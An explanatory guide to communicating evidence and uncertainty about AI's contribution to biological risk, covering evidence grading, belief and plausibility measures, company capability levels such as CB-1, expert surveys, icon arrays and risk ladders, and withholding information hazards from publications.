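Here is one reasonable grading, in the spirit of GRADE, of three claims about AI and biology.

| Claim | Estimate | Strength of evidence | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| In mid-2025, AI made novices more accurate on hard biology questions | From about 5% to 17% correct | Moderate | The difference is clear, but ten people supplied the human results on six of eight benchmarks |
| In mid-2025, AI raised novices' chance of success at core laboratory tasks | 1.32 times (0.69 to 2.35) | Low | One careful trial, in which nine people completed all three tasks |
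| Future AI could raise the annual chance of a bioterrorist epidemic | From 0.15% to 1.0% | Very low | Most inputs are judgements, and there are almost no events to check them against |

The evidence is weaker for claims that are closer to actual harm, so a writer who reports only the best-supported result will tend to report the one that matters least to the public.

Readers may mistake weak evidence for a small risk, so a full sentence that gives the reason is safer than a label such as "low confidence." For example, a writer could say, "The evidence for this is weak because only nine people completed the tasks."

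Confidence in an argument can be expressed as a number. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) compares it to a forecaster who predicts sunshine and is wrong one time in 20. The forecast is "sunny", and the confidence in it is 95%. The paper examines part of a safety case, a structured argument that an AI system is safe enough to release. That part addressed misuse in cyberattacks and had seven components that all had to hold. A developer would need to be 99.3% confident in each component to be 95% confident in the conclusion. With 95% confidence in each, confidence in the conclusion falls to about 70%.

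A developer can be more confident in a weaker claim. It is very hard to show that a system poses no risk, but it may be easier to show that the chance of harm above a given amount is no more than 1%. A company's modest assurance may therefore be a sign of careful work rather than hidden danger.

### The half-seen die

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (CSET, 2026), Lohn argues that a single probability is the wrong tool when uncertainty comes more from ignorance than from chance. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. The paper is about AI catastrophes in general, but the same problem arises in biology.

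Suppose you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Lohn gives three answers to how strongly you should expect a star on the next roll.

| Measure | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | How much of the evidence supports a star? | 1/6, because one side certainly has one |
| Probability | How likely is a star? | 1/3, if the hidden sides are like the ones you have seen |
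| Plausibility | How much is left after removing the evidence against a star? | 4/6, because only two sides are certainly blank |

The gap between belief and plausibility, 3/6, is ignorance. It shrinks as you look at more sides, and once you have seen all six, the three measures are equal.

Lohn describes an expert's view with three shares that add up to 1: evidence for the event, evidence against it, and ignorance. For the die, these shares are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. The probability is the share for the event divided by the sum of the shares for and against. Two experts can therefore both give a probability of 0.25 but have very different shares of ignorance.

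| | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert with full evidence | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Expert with almost none | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.25 | 0.997 |

An official should treat these two experts differently because further research can't change the first expert's estimate but could move the second's almost anywhere. In the second case, it may be sensible to pay for a study before making an expensive decision.

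The three shares can also show what people disagree about. In one study of existential risk from AI, a concerned group put the probability at 0.25 and a sceptical group at 0.001. Both groups could have given belief in catastrophe the same share, 0.0005, and differed only in how much evidence they saw against it. Lohn doesn't think this happened, because the groups' reasons suggest that their beliefs differed too, but nobody had asked the questions that would settle it.

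### The case for a single probability

Officials need a single probability to make a decision. Suppose belief in an outbreak that would kill 100,000 people is 0.1% and plausibility is 60%. Expected deaths then lie between 100 and 60,000, and the theory provides no rule for choosing a value in that range. Anyone who sets a budget has in effect chosen a probability, and it is better to choose it openly.

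Belief is also a poor guide to betting. On the die, belief in a star is 1/6 and belief in no star is 2/6. Someone who used these values to set fair prices for tickets that pay £6 would sell the "star" ticket for £1 and the "no star" ticket for £2. One ticket must win, so the seller loses £3 on every roll. Defenders of the theory reply that belief measures evidence and was never meant to be a price. They have a good point, but they are conceding that a decision needs something more than belief.

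The two-expert example is also weaker than it looks. The expert with almost no evidence reaches 0.25 only because Lohn's formula leaves out the expert's ignorance. Splitting that ignorance evenly between "will happen" and "won't happen" would give the expert a probability of about 0.5. A sensible expert in that position might refuse to give a figure.

Combining experts' estimates causes further trouble. Lohn gives the example of two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If they assign the rest of their belief to ignorance, their combined belief in a catastrophe is 0.32, higher than either expert's own. If they assign the rest to there being no catastrophe, it is 0.03 or 0.042, depending on the rule used to combine them. The same two statements can therefore produce answers that differ about tenfold. These rules also assume that the experts are independent, but experts who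 have read the same few trials are not. Lohn offers another method for that case, and acknowledges that the rules can give paradoxical results and that experts have had more practice at estimating probabilities.

Writers can express thin evidence with probability too, if they add how far the estimate might move. If you looked at a fourth side of the half-seen die and found a star, the probability would rise from 1/3 to 1/2. If you had already seen all six sides, another look wouldn't change the probability. To show that the evidence is thin, a writer could say "One good trial could double or halve this estimate," which readers can understand without learning any new terms.

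On balance, it is best to keep the probability and add answers to Lohn's two questions about how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. Even the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who has often criticized belief and plausibility, has praised them as a language for describing evidence. But the belief and plausibility numbers should stay out of public material. Most readers would take "a plausibility of 99.7%" to mean near certainty, even though any danger that nobody had studied would have a plausibility just as high.

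For AI and outbreaks, the answers might read: "The evidence that AI will help cause an outbreak comes from tests of models and a few trials, none of which measured attacks. The evidence against this comes mostly from past attackers, who failed without AI, and from novices who had difficulty in the laboratory when using older models."

### What "cannot rule out" means

In Lohn's terms, "we cannot rule out X" means only that the plausibility of X is above zero. A speaker could truthfully say it while being 99% sure that X is false or 90% sure that X is true.

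The phrase became common in AI safety reports because companies attached precautions to it. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had reached a danger threshold for weapons, though it did not conclude that the model had reached it. That July, OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT agent as "High" capability in biology while stating that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

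The choice of default matters because the tests are imperfect. Suppose a test misses a dangerous ability half the time, and it finds none in a model. A company that requires proof of danger will leave the model below the threshold, while one that requires proof of safety will apply the protections. The companies label the same model differently, based on the same result, only because their rules differ.

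The news site gentic.news argues that weak measurement biases companies towards concluding that a threshold has not been crossed, and it suggests intermediate warning levels. Google DeepMind's framework already had a similar alert in 2025, set below the formal threshold so that precautions could start early.

Anthropic now uses two capability levels for chemical and biological weapons. In a September 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5.1, it defined CB-1 as the ability to meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model reaches CB-2 if it can substitute for the rare experts needed to make a new kind of weapon. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

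The verbs need as much care as the levels:

| Date and model | Anthropic's position on help with known weapons |
|---|---|
| June 2026, Claude Mythos 5 | "Difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level knowledge could use it this way |
| July 2026, Claude Opus 5 | "We treat the model as having CB-1 capabilities" |
| September 2026, Claude Mythos 5.1 | "We judge that the model has CB-1 capabilities" |

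A company can "treat" a model as having an ability, as a precaution, without "judging" that the model has it. The June wording comes from a newsletter article, *Behold Mythos!*, while gentic.news reported that Anthropic had concluded that the same model met CB-1. The two accounts would give readers different ideas of how sure the company was. It is safest to check the company's own document and keep its verb.

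The definitions also change. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of the report on the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, the policy that Anthropic adopted in February 2026 puts less weight on yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes an updated threshold for novel weapons. Comparing CB-2 decisions from before and after August therefore requires checking that the level still means the same thing.

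### What a risk level does not claim

A level is a claim about what a model can do, not how likely an attack is. Anthropic judged the catastrophic risk from known weapons to be very low for Mythos Preview, given its precautions, according to *Section 1* of the same online summary. "Anthropic's model can help make bioweapons" and "Anthropic thinks the risk is very low" could therefore both be fair headlines about the company's position.

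A level also doesn't describe what the public will get from the model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of one model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos.

A company can change its safeguards without changing its assessment of the risk. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company reduced Fable 5's blocks on biology requests by about 85% because too many were false alarms. It kept blocking dual-use work such as virology. The change mainly reduced false alarms, but readers of the headline might think the company had become less worried about the danger.

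The threshold for the next level is often unclear. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with Anthropic that the November model falls short of CB-2 but asks what result would have met the threshold. In one exercise, teams of biologists used the model on a hard problem involving viruses that infect bacteria, and no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with an earlier model. Thirteen of 16 participants said they couldn't have finished within the 16 hours without the model. The graders' estimates and participants' answers are opinions, and there was no comparison group, so they are weak evidence of uplift. Anthropic also found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". A communicator can report all this but should add that there was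 no published score at which the model would have counted as reaching CB-2.

The experiments on wording suggest how the public may take "cannot rule out". Like "a small chance", the phrase names the danger, so it probably leads people to think of ways the danger could come about. It also gives no number to limit their imagination. That is an inference from climate forecasts, and someone should test it. Meanwhile, a plain version for the September report might be:

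Anthropic judged in September 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic also thought, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the experts needed to develop a new one. Neither judgment is an estimate of how likely an attack is.

### How the expert argument has moved

In December 2024, Peppin and colleagues concluded that the available research did not show an immediate risk from the language models or biological tools that existed then. They found only four studies of whether chat models helped people plan an attack, one of them the classroom exercise. A RAND study with 45 participants and OpenAI's trial with 100 both included an internet-only group, and neither found a statistically significant gain. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" for Claude 3 but did not fully report its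 methods or the statistical significance. Gryphon Scientific, a contractor, had worked on three of the four studies.

Their criticism of the studies was fair, but their conclusion went a little further than that criticism supports. They took the lack of a significant gain in small trials as a sign that chat models did not meaningfully increase the risk, although trials of that size can easily miss a real effect. They also wrote in a table caption that every study with an internet comparison found a non-significant increase, but the table lists the significance of the Claude 3 result as unclear.

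Writers should now cite the review as a historical source and give its date. Since then, AI has outscored virologists on a difficult test and Anthropic has judged that a model could help with known weapons, although the Active Site trial found no clear gain in the laboratory. The review's main recommendation, that researchers study the whole chain from an idea to actual harm and not just access to information, is still as relevant as it was then.

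Reports of misuse need the same care. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases in which people used its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. It presented them as evidence of dual-use research linked to states of concern and "not of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude" (quoted in Bettelheim and Owens, 2026, *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*).

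### Seventy per cent of whom?

The same news article reported that in a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% believed that AI already meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will within two to three years. But the section on chemical and biological weapons was optional, and only 25 of the 111 respondents answered it (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026, *AI and the Future of National Security*), so the 70% is about 17 people.

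| Answer on the risk of bioweapon development | Share |
|---|---|
| AI already meaningfully increases it | 33% |
| AI will do so within two to three years | 37% |
| AI is unlikely ever to do so | 12% |
| Other answers | 18% |

These 25 people were not a random sample. The organisers recruited through professional networks, everyone was based in the United States, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the sample probably overrepresents people who see AI as an important policy issue. Even if the sample had been random, the interval around 70% would run from roughly 50% to 85%. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, supported the project.

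Adding the first two rows together also hides a disagreement. Seventy per cent see a rise in risk now or soon, but two thirds did not say that AI already raises it. At the launch event, one speaker said that 70% thought AI "already" increases the risk and that another 33% expected it to within two to three years, which adds up to 103%. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) includes the remark uncorrected. A writer who copied it would double the share who see a present danger.

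The speaker, Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, also said that the security specialists agreed with each other more than the people Hopkins usually talks to, who build biological AI models or have laboratory experience. This is one person's impression, not a survey of biologists, but it is a good reason not to write "experts agree" when all the experts come from one profession.

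The written answers are more informative than the percentages. Most respondents accepted that AI can help design pathogens. They disagreed about whether design matters much when someone still has to produce and spread the pathogen, and about whether small groups or states are the greater threat.

### Neither false balance nor false consensus

An article creates false balance when it gives two sides equal weight despite unequal evidence, and false consensus when it hides real disagreement among experts. The same article can do both, because experts disagree far more about some claims than about others.

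Few would dispute that AI helps novices answer biology questions, so quoting an opponent of that claim would exaggerate the disagreement. People do disagree about whether AI has meaningfully raised the overall risk, and a writer should describe the positions and what divides them. The evidence doesn't support claims that an AI-assisted epidemic is certain or that one is impossible, and a writer needn't give such a claim equal space just because a famous person made it.

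Reporting how many people hold a view helps only if the writer says who was counted and what they were asked. It also helps to check whether people who seem to disagree are talking about the same thing. For example, two people can both be right if one says "the risk is real," meaning that an attack is plausible, and the other says "there is no evidence of risk," meaning that an attack should be considered unlikely.

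Here is a short account of the disagreement that avoids both mistakes:

Specialists disagree about how much AI adds to the danger of biological weapons. Of about 25 US security experts questioned in 2026 (not a representative sample), a third said AI already meaningfully raises the risk, slightly more expected it to within two to three years, and about one in eight thought it never would. Most specialists accept that AI can help with design and information, but they disagree about how much that helps someone who still has to make and spread a weapon.

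### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Admitting uncertainty usually reduces trust only slightly, and the size of the reduction depends on how the uncertainty is expressed. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people in total, including one on the BBC News website. People read figures on subjects such as unemployment, migration and global warming, with or without a statement of uncertainty. They noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly. Most of the fall came from verbal statements, such as saying that the true figure could be higher or lower. Numerical ranges reduced trust less, which is another reason to prefer them.

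Admitting uncertainty can increase trust, depending on how the uncertainty is described. In *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists' predictions* (2019), Howe and colleagues gave a national sample of Americans predictions of sea-level rise. Adding both a best and a worst case to the prediction raised trust in the scientists, but adding only the worst case did not. The gain disappeared when participants were also told that nobody could quantify the full effects because storm surges are unpredictable.

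That last result is awkward for AI and biology, where much of the uncertainty has no known bounds. A writer can give both ends of the best-supported range, but leaving out the unquantifiable part to win trust would be deceptive. The experiment suggests that including it removes the gain in trust, but that loss is acceptable.

Labelling evidence as weak reduces trust in the information. Schneider, Freeman and colleagues tested this in 2021 with 2,140 Americans, in *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health information about COVID-19*. Participants saw a graphic on how well eye protection prevents infection. Those told that the quality of the evidence was "low" trusted the information less than those who saw no label, by a quarter of a standard deviation. This means the average person without the label was more trusting than about 60% of those with it.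 A "high" label made no significant difference compared with no label.

So people who saw no label responded as if the evidence were good. If readers treat AI risk the same way, failing to tell them that the evidence is weak makes an estimate seem better founded than it is. The fall in trust is then a correction, because people should trust weak evidence less.

*Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (Kerr, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) compared persuasive messages with balanced ones that gave risks, benefits and uncertainties. People in the UK found the balanced message about COVID-19 vaccines as trustworthy as the persuasive one, and the balanced message about nuclear power more trustworthy. Balance helped most with people who began neutral or opposed. However, the persuasive message about nuclear power produced more support for nuclear power,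 even though people trusted the message less. Campaigners may therefore lose some influence by being open, but this matters less to someone whose aim is to inform.

*A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) found that reports of disagreement among scientists tended to have negative effects, whereas numerical error ranges usually had neutral or positive ones. None of this research concerned AI and biology, where many people have no settled opinion and the experts often work for the companies involved, so the effects could be larger or smaller there.

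It is best to explain the disagreement as well as report it. Readers can see from "Experts disagree mainly about how many people would try" what is in dispute and what sort of evidence could settle it, whereas "Experts are divided" may sound as though nobody knows anything. The explanation is more informative, though whether it protects trust is untested.

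## Choose pictures and comparisons for small probabilities

A reader can understand the sentence "forecasters put the chance of a major outbreak in 2028 at 0.3%" without knowing whether 0.3% is a lot. Some people round it to zero, and others think only about the outbreak. If the outbreak would kill 100,000 people, the expected number of deaths is 300, but the first group in effect treats it as zero and the second as 100,000.

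People can dismiss a small probability or, if they concentrate on the harm, overestimate it. In the 1970s, psychologists told some people that driving without a seat belt carries a 0.001% chance of a disabling injury on each trip, and told others that the chance is 33% over 50 years. Both figures describe the same danger, but people given the 50-year figure were more inclined to avoid it. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 161 articles on health risks and found moderate evidence that stories about victims make an event seem more probable, even when the correct number appears beside them.

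In *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, Freeman, Kerr and colleagues (2021) surveyed 5,520 people in the UK about the chance of dying from COVID-19 after catching it. People who were good with numbers tended to see less risk, particularly when the probability was low. A picture that works for a 12% risk may therefore not work for a 0.3% risk.

### Icon arrays

An icon array is a grid of identical dots, squares or figures, often 100 or 1,000 of them, with a few coloured to show how often an event is expected. The uncoloured icons keep the denominator visible. Arrays that readers will compare should have the same number of icons.

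Leaving the uncoloured icons out of an icon array makes a chance look larger, and Ancker and colleagues rate the evidence for this as strong. A chance tends to look smaller in a complete array than in numbers, although several experiments found no difference. Adding a complete array to a number such as "4 in 100" usually doesn't change how large the chance seems, so giving both is the more neutral choice. The shape of the icons doesn't affect how large the chance seems, and scattering the coloured icons instead of grouping them probably doesn't either.

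Most of these experiments used risks much larger than 0.3%. *Icon arrays reduce concern over COVID-19 vaccine side effects* (Fansher, Adkins and colleagues, 2022) is an exception. Its first experiment began in April 2021, two days after US health authorities paused a COVID-19 vaccine over six cases of a rare blood clot in about 6.8 million doses. All 1,052 participants received this news, and some also scrolled through a million dots, one of them red. On a scale from 0 (no more averse to the vaccine than before) to 1 (much more averse), people averaged 0.53 with the dots and 0.66 without them. In a second experiment with 851 people, the averages were 0.52 and 0.63.

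A third group in the second experiment saw the same million dots with 10,000 coloured green for lives the vaccine would save. Their average was 0.49, not clearly better than with the red dot alone. Fansher and colleagues acknowledge that scrolling may simply have taught people how big a million is. They measured aversion, not understanding, so the result shows only that the array calmed people. Calming people may be appropriate for a one-in-a-million side effect, but it could be a mistake for an outbreak, where the single coloured dot stands for 100,000 deaths.

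Designers often recommend icon arrays for people who struggle with numbers, but the evidence is mixed. *Comparing the impact of an icon array versus a bar graph* cites a survey in which people on Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people with low incomes, understood risks better from bar graphs. Bar graphs may also make a chance look larger. Skill at reading graphs is separate from skill with numbers and, according to *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, predicts who benefits from a picture.

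### Risk ladders

A risk ladder is a vertical scale with small risks at the bottom, large ones at the top and a marker for the risk in question. A well-known version for radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses, shows how many cigarettes a day would be as dangerous as each radon level.

Keller, Siegrist and Visschers (2009), in *Effect of Risk Ladder Format on Risk Perception*, showed 257 people a low, medium or high radon risk on a ladder with or without the smoking comparison. With the comparison, both people who were good with numbers and people who were poor with them could generally tell the three levels apart. It seems to help those who are poor with numbers most. However, each combination of numerical skill, risk level and ladder had only about 21 people, and the key result only just reached statistical significance. Cigarettes are also an awkward comparison because smokers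 and non-smokers may judge them differently, according to IMI PROTECT's *An example of risk ladder*.

In *High Risk or Low* (Sandman, Weinstein and Miller, 1994), New Jersey homeowners imagined a given level of radon or asbestos at home. The threat they perceived depended on how high that level stood on the risk ladder, so a designer can raise or lower alarm by choosing where the ladder starts and ends.

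Small probabilities usually require a logarithmic ladder, on which each rung is ten times the one below. Freeman and colleagues found that 21 of 29 interviewees were confused by this scale or thought it unfair. One objected that the 12% risk "has been manipulated to look higher". Yet in a survey experiment, people who saw 12% on a logarithmic ladder rated the risk at 40 out of 100 on average, not significantly different from 39 for an ordinary ladder. Trust was slightly lower with the logarithmic ladder (4.0 against 4.2 out of 7). Freeman and colleagues call that difference significant in their discussion, but their reported result was just short of significance (p = 0.06).

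The experiment also included a 0.1% risk, which would have been much more relevant to rare outbreaks. The team didn't analyse those answers, because some participants had seen a faulty graphic.

### Drawing the uncertainty

An error bar is a line that shows the interval around an estimate. Even experts misread error bars, according to Schneider and colleagues. A bar from 0.005% to 1%, the lower and upper quartiles of the 77 forecasters' answers, needs a label such as "half of the forecasters gave answers in this range". Without one, many scientists will take it for a 95% confidence interval.

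A density plot is a curve that is higher where values are more likely. People read these plots more accurately, and with less effort, than text or summary statistics. With small probabilities, though, the shape depends heavily on whether the axis is ordinary or logarithmic. On an ordinary axis, the forecasters' upper quartile is more than twice as far from the median as the lower quartile, so opinion seems to skew towards higher risk. On a logarithmic axis, the lower quartile is more than three times as far from the median as the upper quartile, so opinion seems to skew towards lower risk. Plotting one dot for each forecaster has the same problem, but the result looks like a set of opinions instead of a measurement.

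The US "cone of uncertainty" for hurricanes marks where the storm's centre will probably go, but many people think the widening cone shows the storm growing. Drawing several simulated tracks as separate lines reduces that mistake, although people overestimate the danger when a line crosses their home town. Schneider and colleagues also describe a test of the 34 kinds of COVID-19 chart on a US government website. Forecast charts with six or more models raised people's estimates of the risk more than charts with shading or intervals did. A chart with many AI scenarios could also raise people's estimates, even if all the scenarios rest on the same few guesses.

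Another approach shows one possible outcome at a time, like frames in a film, to give viewers a sense of how often each occurs. This suits events that happen fairly often, but not rare ones. If each frame lasted a second and showed one possible version of 2028, a viewer would wait five and a half minutes on average for the first outbreak. More than four in five people who watched for a minute would see none, and the rest would probably think outbreaks were common. Ancker, Benda and Zikmund-Fisher (2024), in *Insufficient evidence for interactive or animated graphics for communicating probability*, also give little reason to prefer animation.

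### Comparisons with other hazards

Lightning is the usual yardstick for a small probability. Schneider and colleagues found the phrase "struck by lightning" in 136 UK newspaper articles that mentioned COVID-19 vaccines. The comparison can support almost any message. Take the yearly chance of being struck as one in a million, and suppose the outbreak would kill 100,000 of the world's 8 billion people:

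- "A major outbreak in 2028 is 3,000 times as likely as your being struck by lightning that year."
- "You are 27 times as likely to be struck by lightning in 2028 as to die in a major outbreak."

Both sentences follow from the 0.3% estimate. The first compares a global disaster with an accident to one person. The second spreads the deaths over everyone alive, so it leaves out the reason to worry about outbreaks in particular, which is that so many people would die at once.

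A fair comparison covers the same period, the same population and the same kind of harm.

| Compared with a 0.3% chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 | Period | Population | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 0.7% chance of the same outbreak if a new trial found fivefold uplift | Same | Same | Same |
| A natural pandemic in 2028 with as many deaths | Same | Same | Same, but with no one to blame |
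| World road deaths in 2028 | Same | Same | Different: many separate accidents, almost certain to happen |
| One person's chance of being struck by lightning in 2028 | Same | Different | Different |
| A smoker's lifetime chance of lung cancer | Different | Different | Different |

The first row is the best choice for most purposes because it compares the risk with itself under another condition. Readers also seem to prefer this. In interviews by Freeman and colleagues, five of six people found the risk of accidental injury irrelevant to COVID-19, whereas seven of eight found a comparison with seasonal flu useful. A description of someone at higher or lower risk from the same disease helped most people. An outbreak has no such individuals to compare, so a writer can instead describe a world with stronger safeguards or one with more capable AI.

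Ancker and colleagues found moderate evidence that comparing a health risk with the chances of other events does not change how large the risk seems. Such comparisons may still help readers tell one level of risk from another, as the smoking figures did on the radon ladder.

### One estimate, drawn two ways

An icon array of the forecasters' estimate could have 1,000 small grey squares in 25 rows of 40, with three coloured dark blue rather than red, because many people associate red with danger. The caption could read, "Imagine 1,000 possible versions of 2028. In the forecasters' median estimate, three of them contain a major human-caused outbreak."

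The ladder is a line 10 centimetres tall, with rungs 2 centimetres apart at 0.001%, 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 100%. A dot marks 0.3%, and shading covers the range from 0.005% to 1%. The last column of this table shows why a linear scale from 0% to 100% wouldn't work.

| Estimate | Coloured squares in 1,000 | Height on the logarithmic ladder | Height on an ordinary ladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005% (lower quartile) | 0.05 | 1.4 cm | 0.005 mm |
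| 0.3% (median) | 3 | 5.0 cm | 0.3 mm |
| 0.7% (median after a trial with fivefold uplift) | 7 | 5.7 cm | 0.7 mm |
| 1% (upper quartile) | 10 | 6.0 cm | 1 mm |

The array doesn't show the disagreement. A second array with ten coloured squares could show the upper quartile, but the lower quartile would fill only a twentieth of a square. Showing it as a whole square would take an array of 20,000 squares, with 60 coloured for the median and 200 for the upper quartile. That would fit on a poster but not on a phone. The array also doesn't show that each coloured square means at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage.

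The ladder shows the disagreement but hides how small the probability is. The dot for 0.3% stands almost halfway up, and a hurried reader may take it for an even chance. If the ladder stopped at 1%, the same dot would be five sixths of the way to the top. The ladder also shows ratios rather than differences, so the step from 0.3% to 0.7% is the same length as the step from 30% to 70%, while on the array the first step adds four squares and the second adds 400.

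For general readers, the array is safer than the ladder, with the range and the number of deaths in the caption. The logarithmic ladder suits people who use such scales at work. A third option is a linear ladder that stops at 2%, with the median at 1.5 centimetres and the upper quartile at 5. Six of seven people whom Freeman and colleagues asked accepted a shortened scale, but they wanted to know why it stopped where it did. The COVID-19 scale stopped at the highest risk anyone faced. Outbreaks have no such natural limit, and some forecasters may have given answers above 2%, so the writer has to state in the caption that the cutoff is arbitrary.

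### A short card against a long report

Pictures and numbers usually reach people as part of a longer document. In *Impact Assessment Card*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) tested whether a single page can replace a full report on an AI system's risks and benefits. The card gives the system's purpose, its risk level under EU law, its benefits, the data it uses, each risk with the measures against it, and where to complain.

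The 235 participants in the United States were AI developers, compliance experts and members of the public. Each person used the card for one system and the report for another, and the systems were a supermarket checkout that recognises faces and a camera that reads licence plates. After reading, people wrote an email for or against the system. Two of the researchers scored each email from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used.

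| | Email score, report | Email score, card | Time, report | Time, card | Preferred the card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s | 58% |
| 65 compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s | 58% |
| 105 members of the public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s | 70% |

The gain of at least a point in every group is large, and it came with less reading time. But the scoring rewarded emails that covered risks, benefits and countermeasures, which are also headings on the card, so people may have written better emails partly because the card gave them an outline. The same team wrote both the card and the report it outperformed. The most important limitation for AI and biology is that nobody tested whether readers understood a probability or how uncertain it was.

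A card on an AI-biology finding would also need the estimate, its range, the strength of the evidence and the date of the models. It should probably leave out a coloured risk level, which gives readers a conclusion before they have seen the number. Some participants found Bogucka and colleagues' card too simple for a serious decision, and three in ten members of the public preferred the full report, which readers can open through a code on the card.

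## Leave out what would help an attacker

Some details of a finding about AI and biology shouldn't appear in either a one-page card or the full report it points to. Other scientists need a method to check a claim, but someone might learn from the same method how to misuse the result. Most audiences can judge the claim without the dangerous details, so openness and safety often don't conflict. When they do, it is better to resolve the conflict before a draft circulates.

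### Methods, ideas and attention

An information hazard is true information whose spread could help someone cause harm. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, argue that biosecurity still concentrates on dangerous materials and deals poorly with dangerous information. That information can be:

- a method, which tells someone how to do something harmful;
- an idea, which tells someone that a harmful thing is possible, without instructions;
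- attention, which points someone to a weakness, or to the most promising of many ideas that are already public.

Writers usually recognise a method as dangerous, but they can easily miss the other two. Lewis and colleagues describe how Japan took an international ban on biological weapons as a sign that Western powers thought such weapons useful, which encouraged it to develop its own. American worry about bioterrorism later prompted Al-Qaeda to start a programme. A press release that ranks the attacks experts fear most could have the same effect, even though it contains no method.

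A late attempt at secrecy also draws attention. In 2011, two teams made bird flu viruses that could spread between mammals, and a US advisory board recommended against publishing the papers. The long public dispute that followed showed everyone which experiments experts found most alarming.

Crawford, Adamson and Ladish treat the dangers of secrecy as seriously as the dangers of sharing. In 2001, Australian researchers trying to control mice found that they had made a mouse virus able to kill vaccinated animals. The Australian government judged it safer to publish, partly because another group might otherwise make the same kind of change to a more dangerous virus without realising what the change could do.

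### Four questions about each detail

The decision is easier to make for one detail at a time than for a whole document.

**What does the audience need for its decision?** Scientists who monitor wild birds need to know which flu mutations to look for, but newspaper readers don't. Citing outcomes alone is enough to show the public that laboratory accidents happen. *Biosecurity in an age of open science*, for example, mentions incidents at three laboratories in 2003 and 2004 that infected six people with the original SARS virus.

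A fact may be public only in the sense that a specialist could find it in a technical paper. Explaining it in plain language alongside related facts can make it much more useful to an attacker. After the mouse virus paper, other scientists at the same institution said that the result had been predictable. It may have been predictable to them, but not to an amateur.

How much a published detail would help an attacker depends on how hard it is to find and who might misuse it. Lewis and colleagues compare a harmful project to a puzzle in which the hardest piece to find is the most dangerous one to publish. A state programme could probably rediscover an easy result, so publishing it would help the programme little, but the same result might get many unskilled people past a step that would have stopped them. A web page can also stay online for decades, and the danger may grow over that time as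 techniques become cheaper.

A journal's reviewers, a government body or the company whose product has the weakness could check the finding privately. Whoever finds a weakness should not create the danger to prove it exists. *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* advises taking as few steps as possible towards a real biological hazard and leaving any laboratory work to professional threat assessors.

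The answers might look like this for an invented study in which testers tried to get suspicious orders past companies that sell synthetic DNA.

| Detail | Public version | Who sees the rest |
|---|---|---|
| How many orders got through | All the figures | Nothing held back |
| What the testers ordered | "Harmless stand-ins for dangerous sequences" | Reviewers |
| How they disguised the orders | Left out | Reviewers and the companies |
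| Which companies failed | Left out until they have fixed the problem | The companies and the regulator |
| Whether the fix worked | New figures from a repeat test | Reviewers |

No one should answer these questions alone. Suppose five teams each discover the same dangerous detail, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). But if every team has a veto, a harmless and useful detail stays secret when even one team is too cautious. The teams would do better to discuss the detail and make one decision together.

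Lewis and colleagues recommend caution when the size of a hazard is uncertain. They add that information clarifying the hazard is very valuable, so caution shouldn't rule out investigating it.

### 40,000 molecules in six hours

The best-known test of these choices came when researchers used a drug-discovery model to search for toxic molecules. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, an international conference on chemical and biological weapons invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina, to speak about how such software could be misused. Fabio Urbina, a senior scientist there, and Sean Ekins, the chief executive, decided to test this. In less than six hours, the model proposed 40,000 molecules, including some known nerve agents and many new structures.

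When Urbina and colleagues published the work in 2022, they withheld details of their method from readers but let the journal's reviewers see them. They had not made any of the molecules or examined whether anyone could. They published the idea itself because it was what they wanted to warn people about. They acknowledged that deleting the molecules would not erase the knowledge of how to recreate them.

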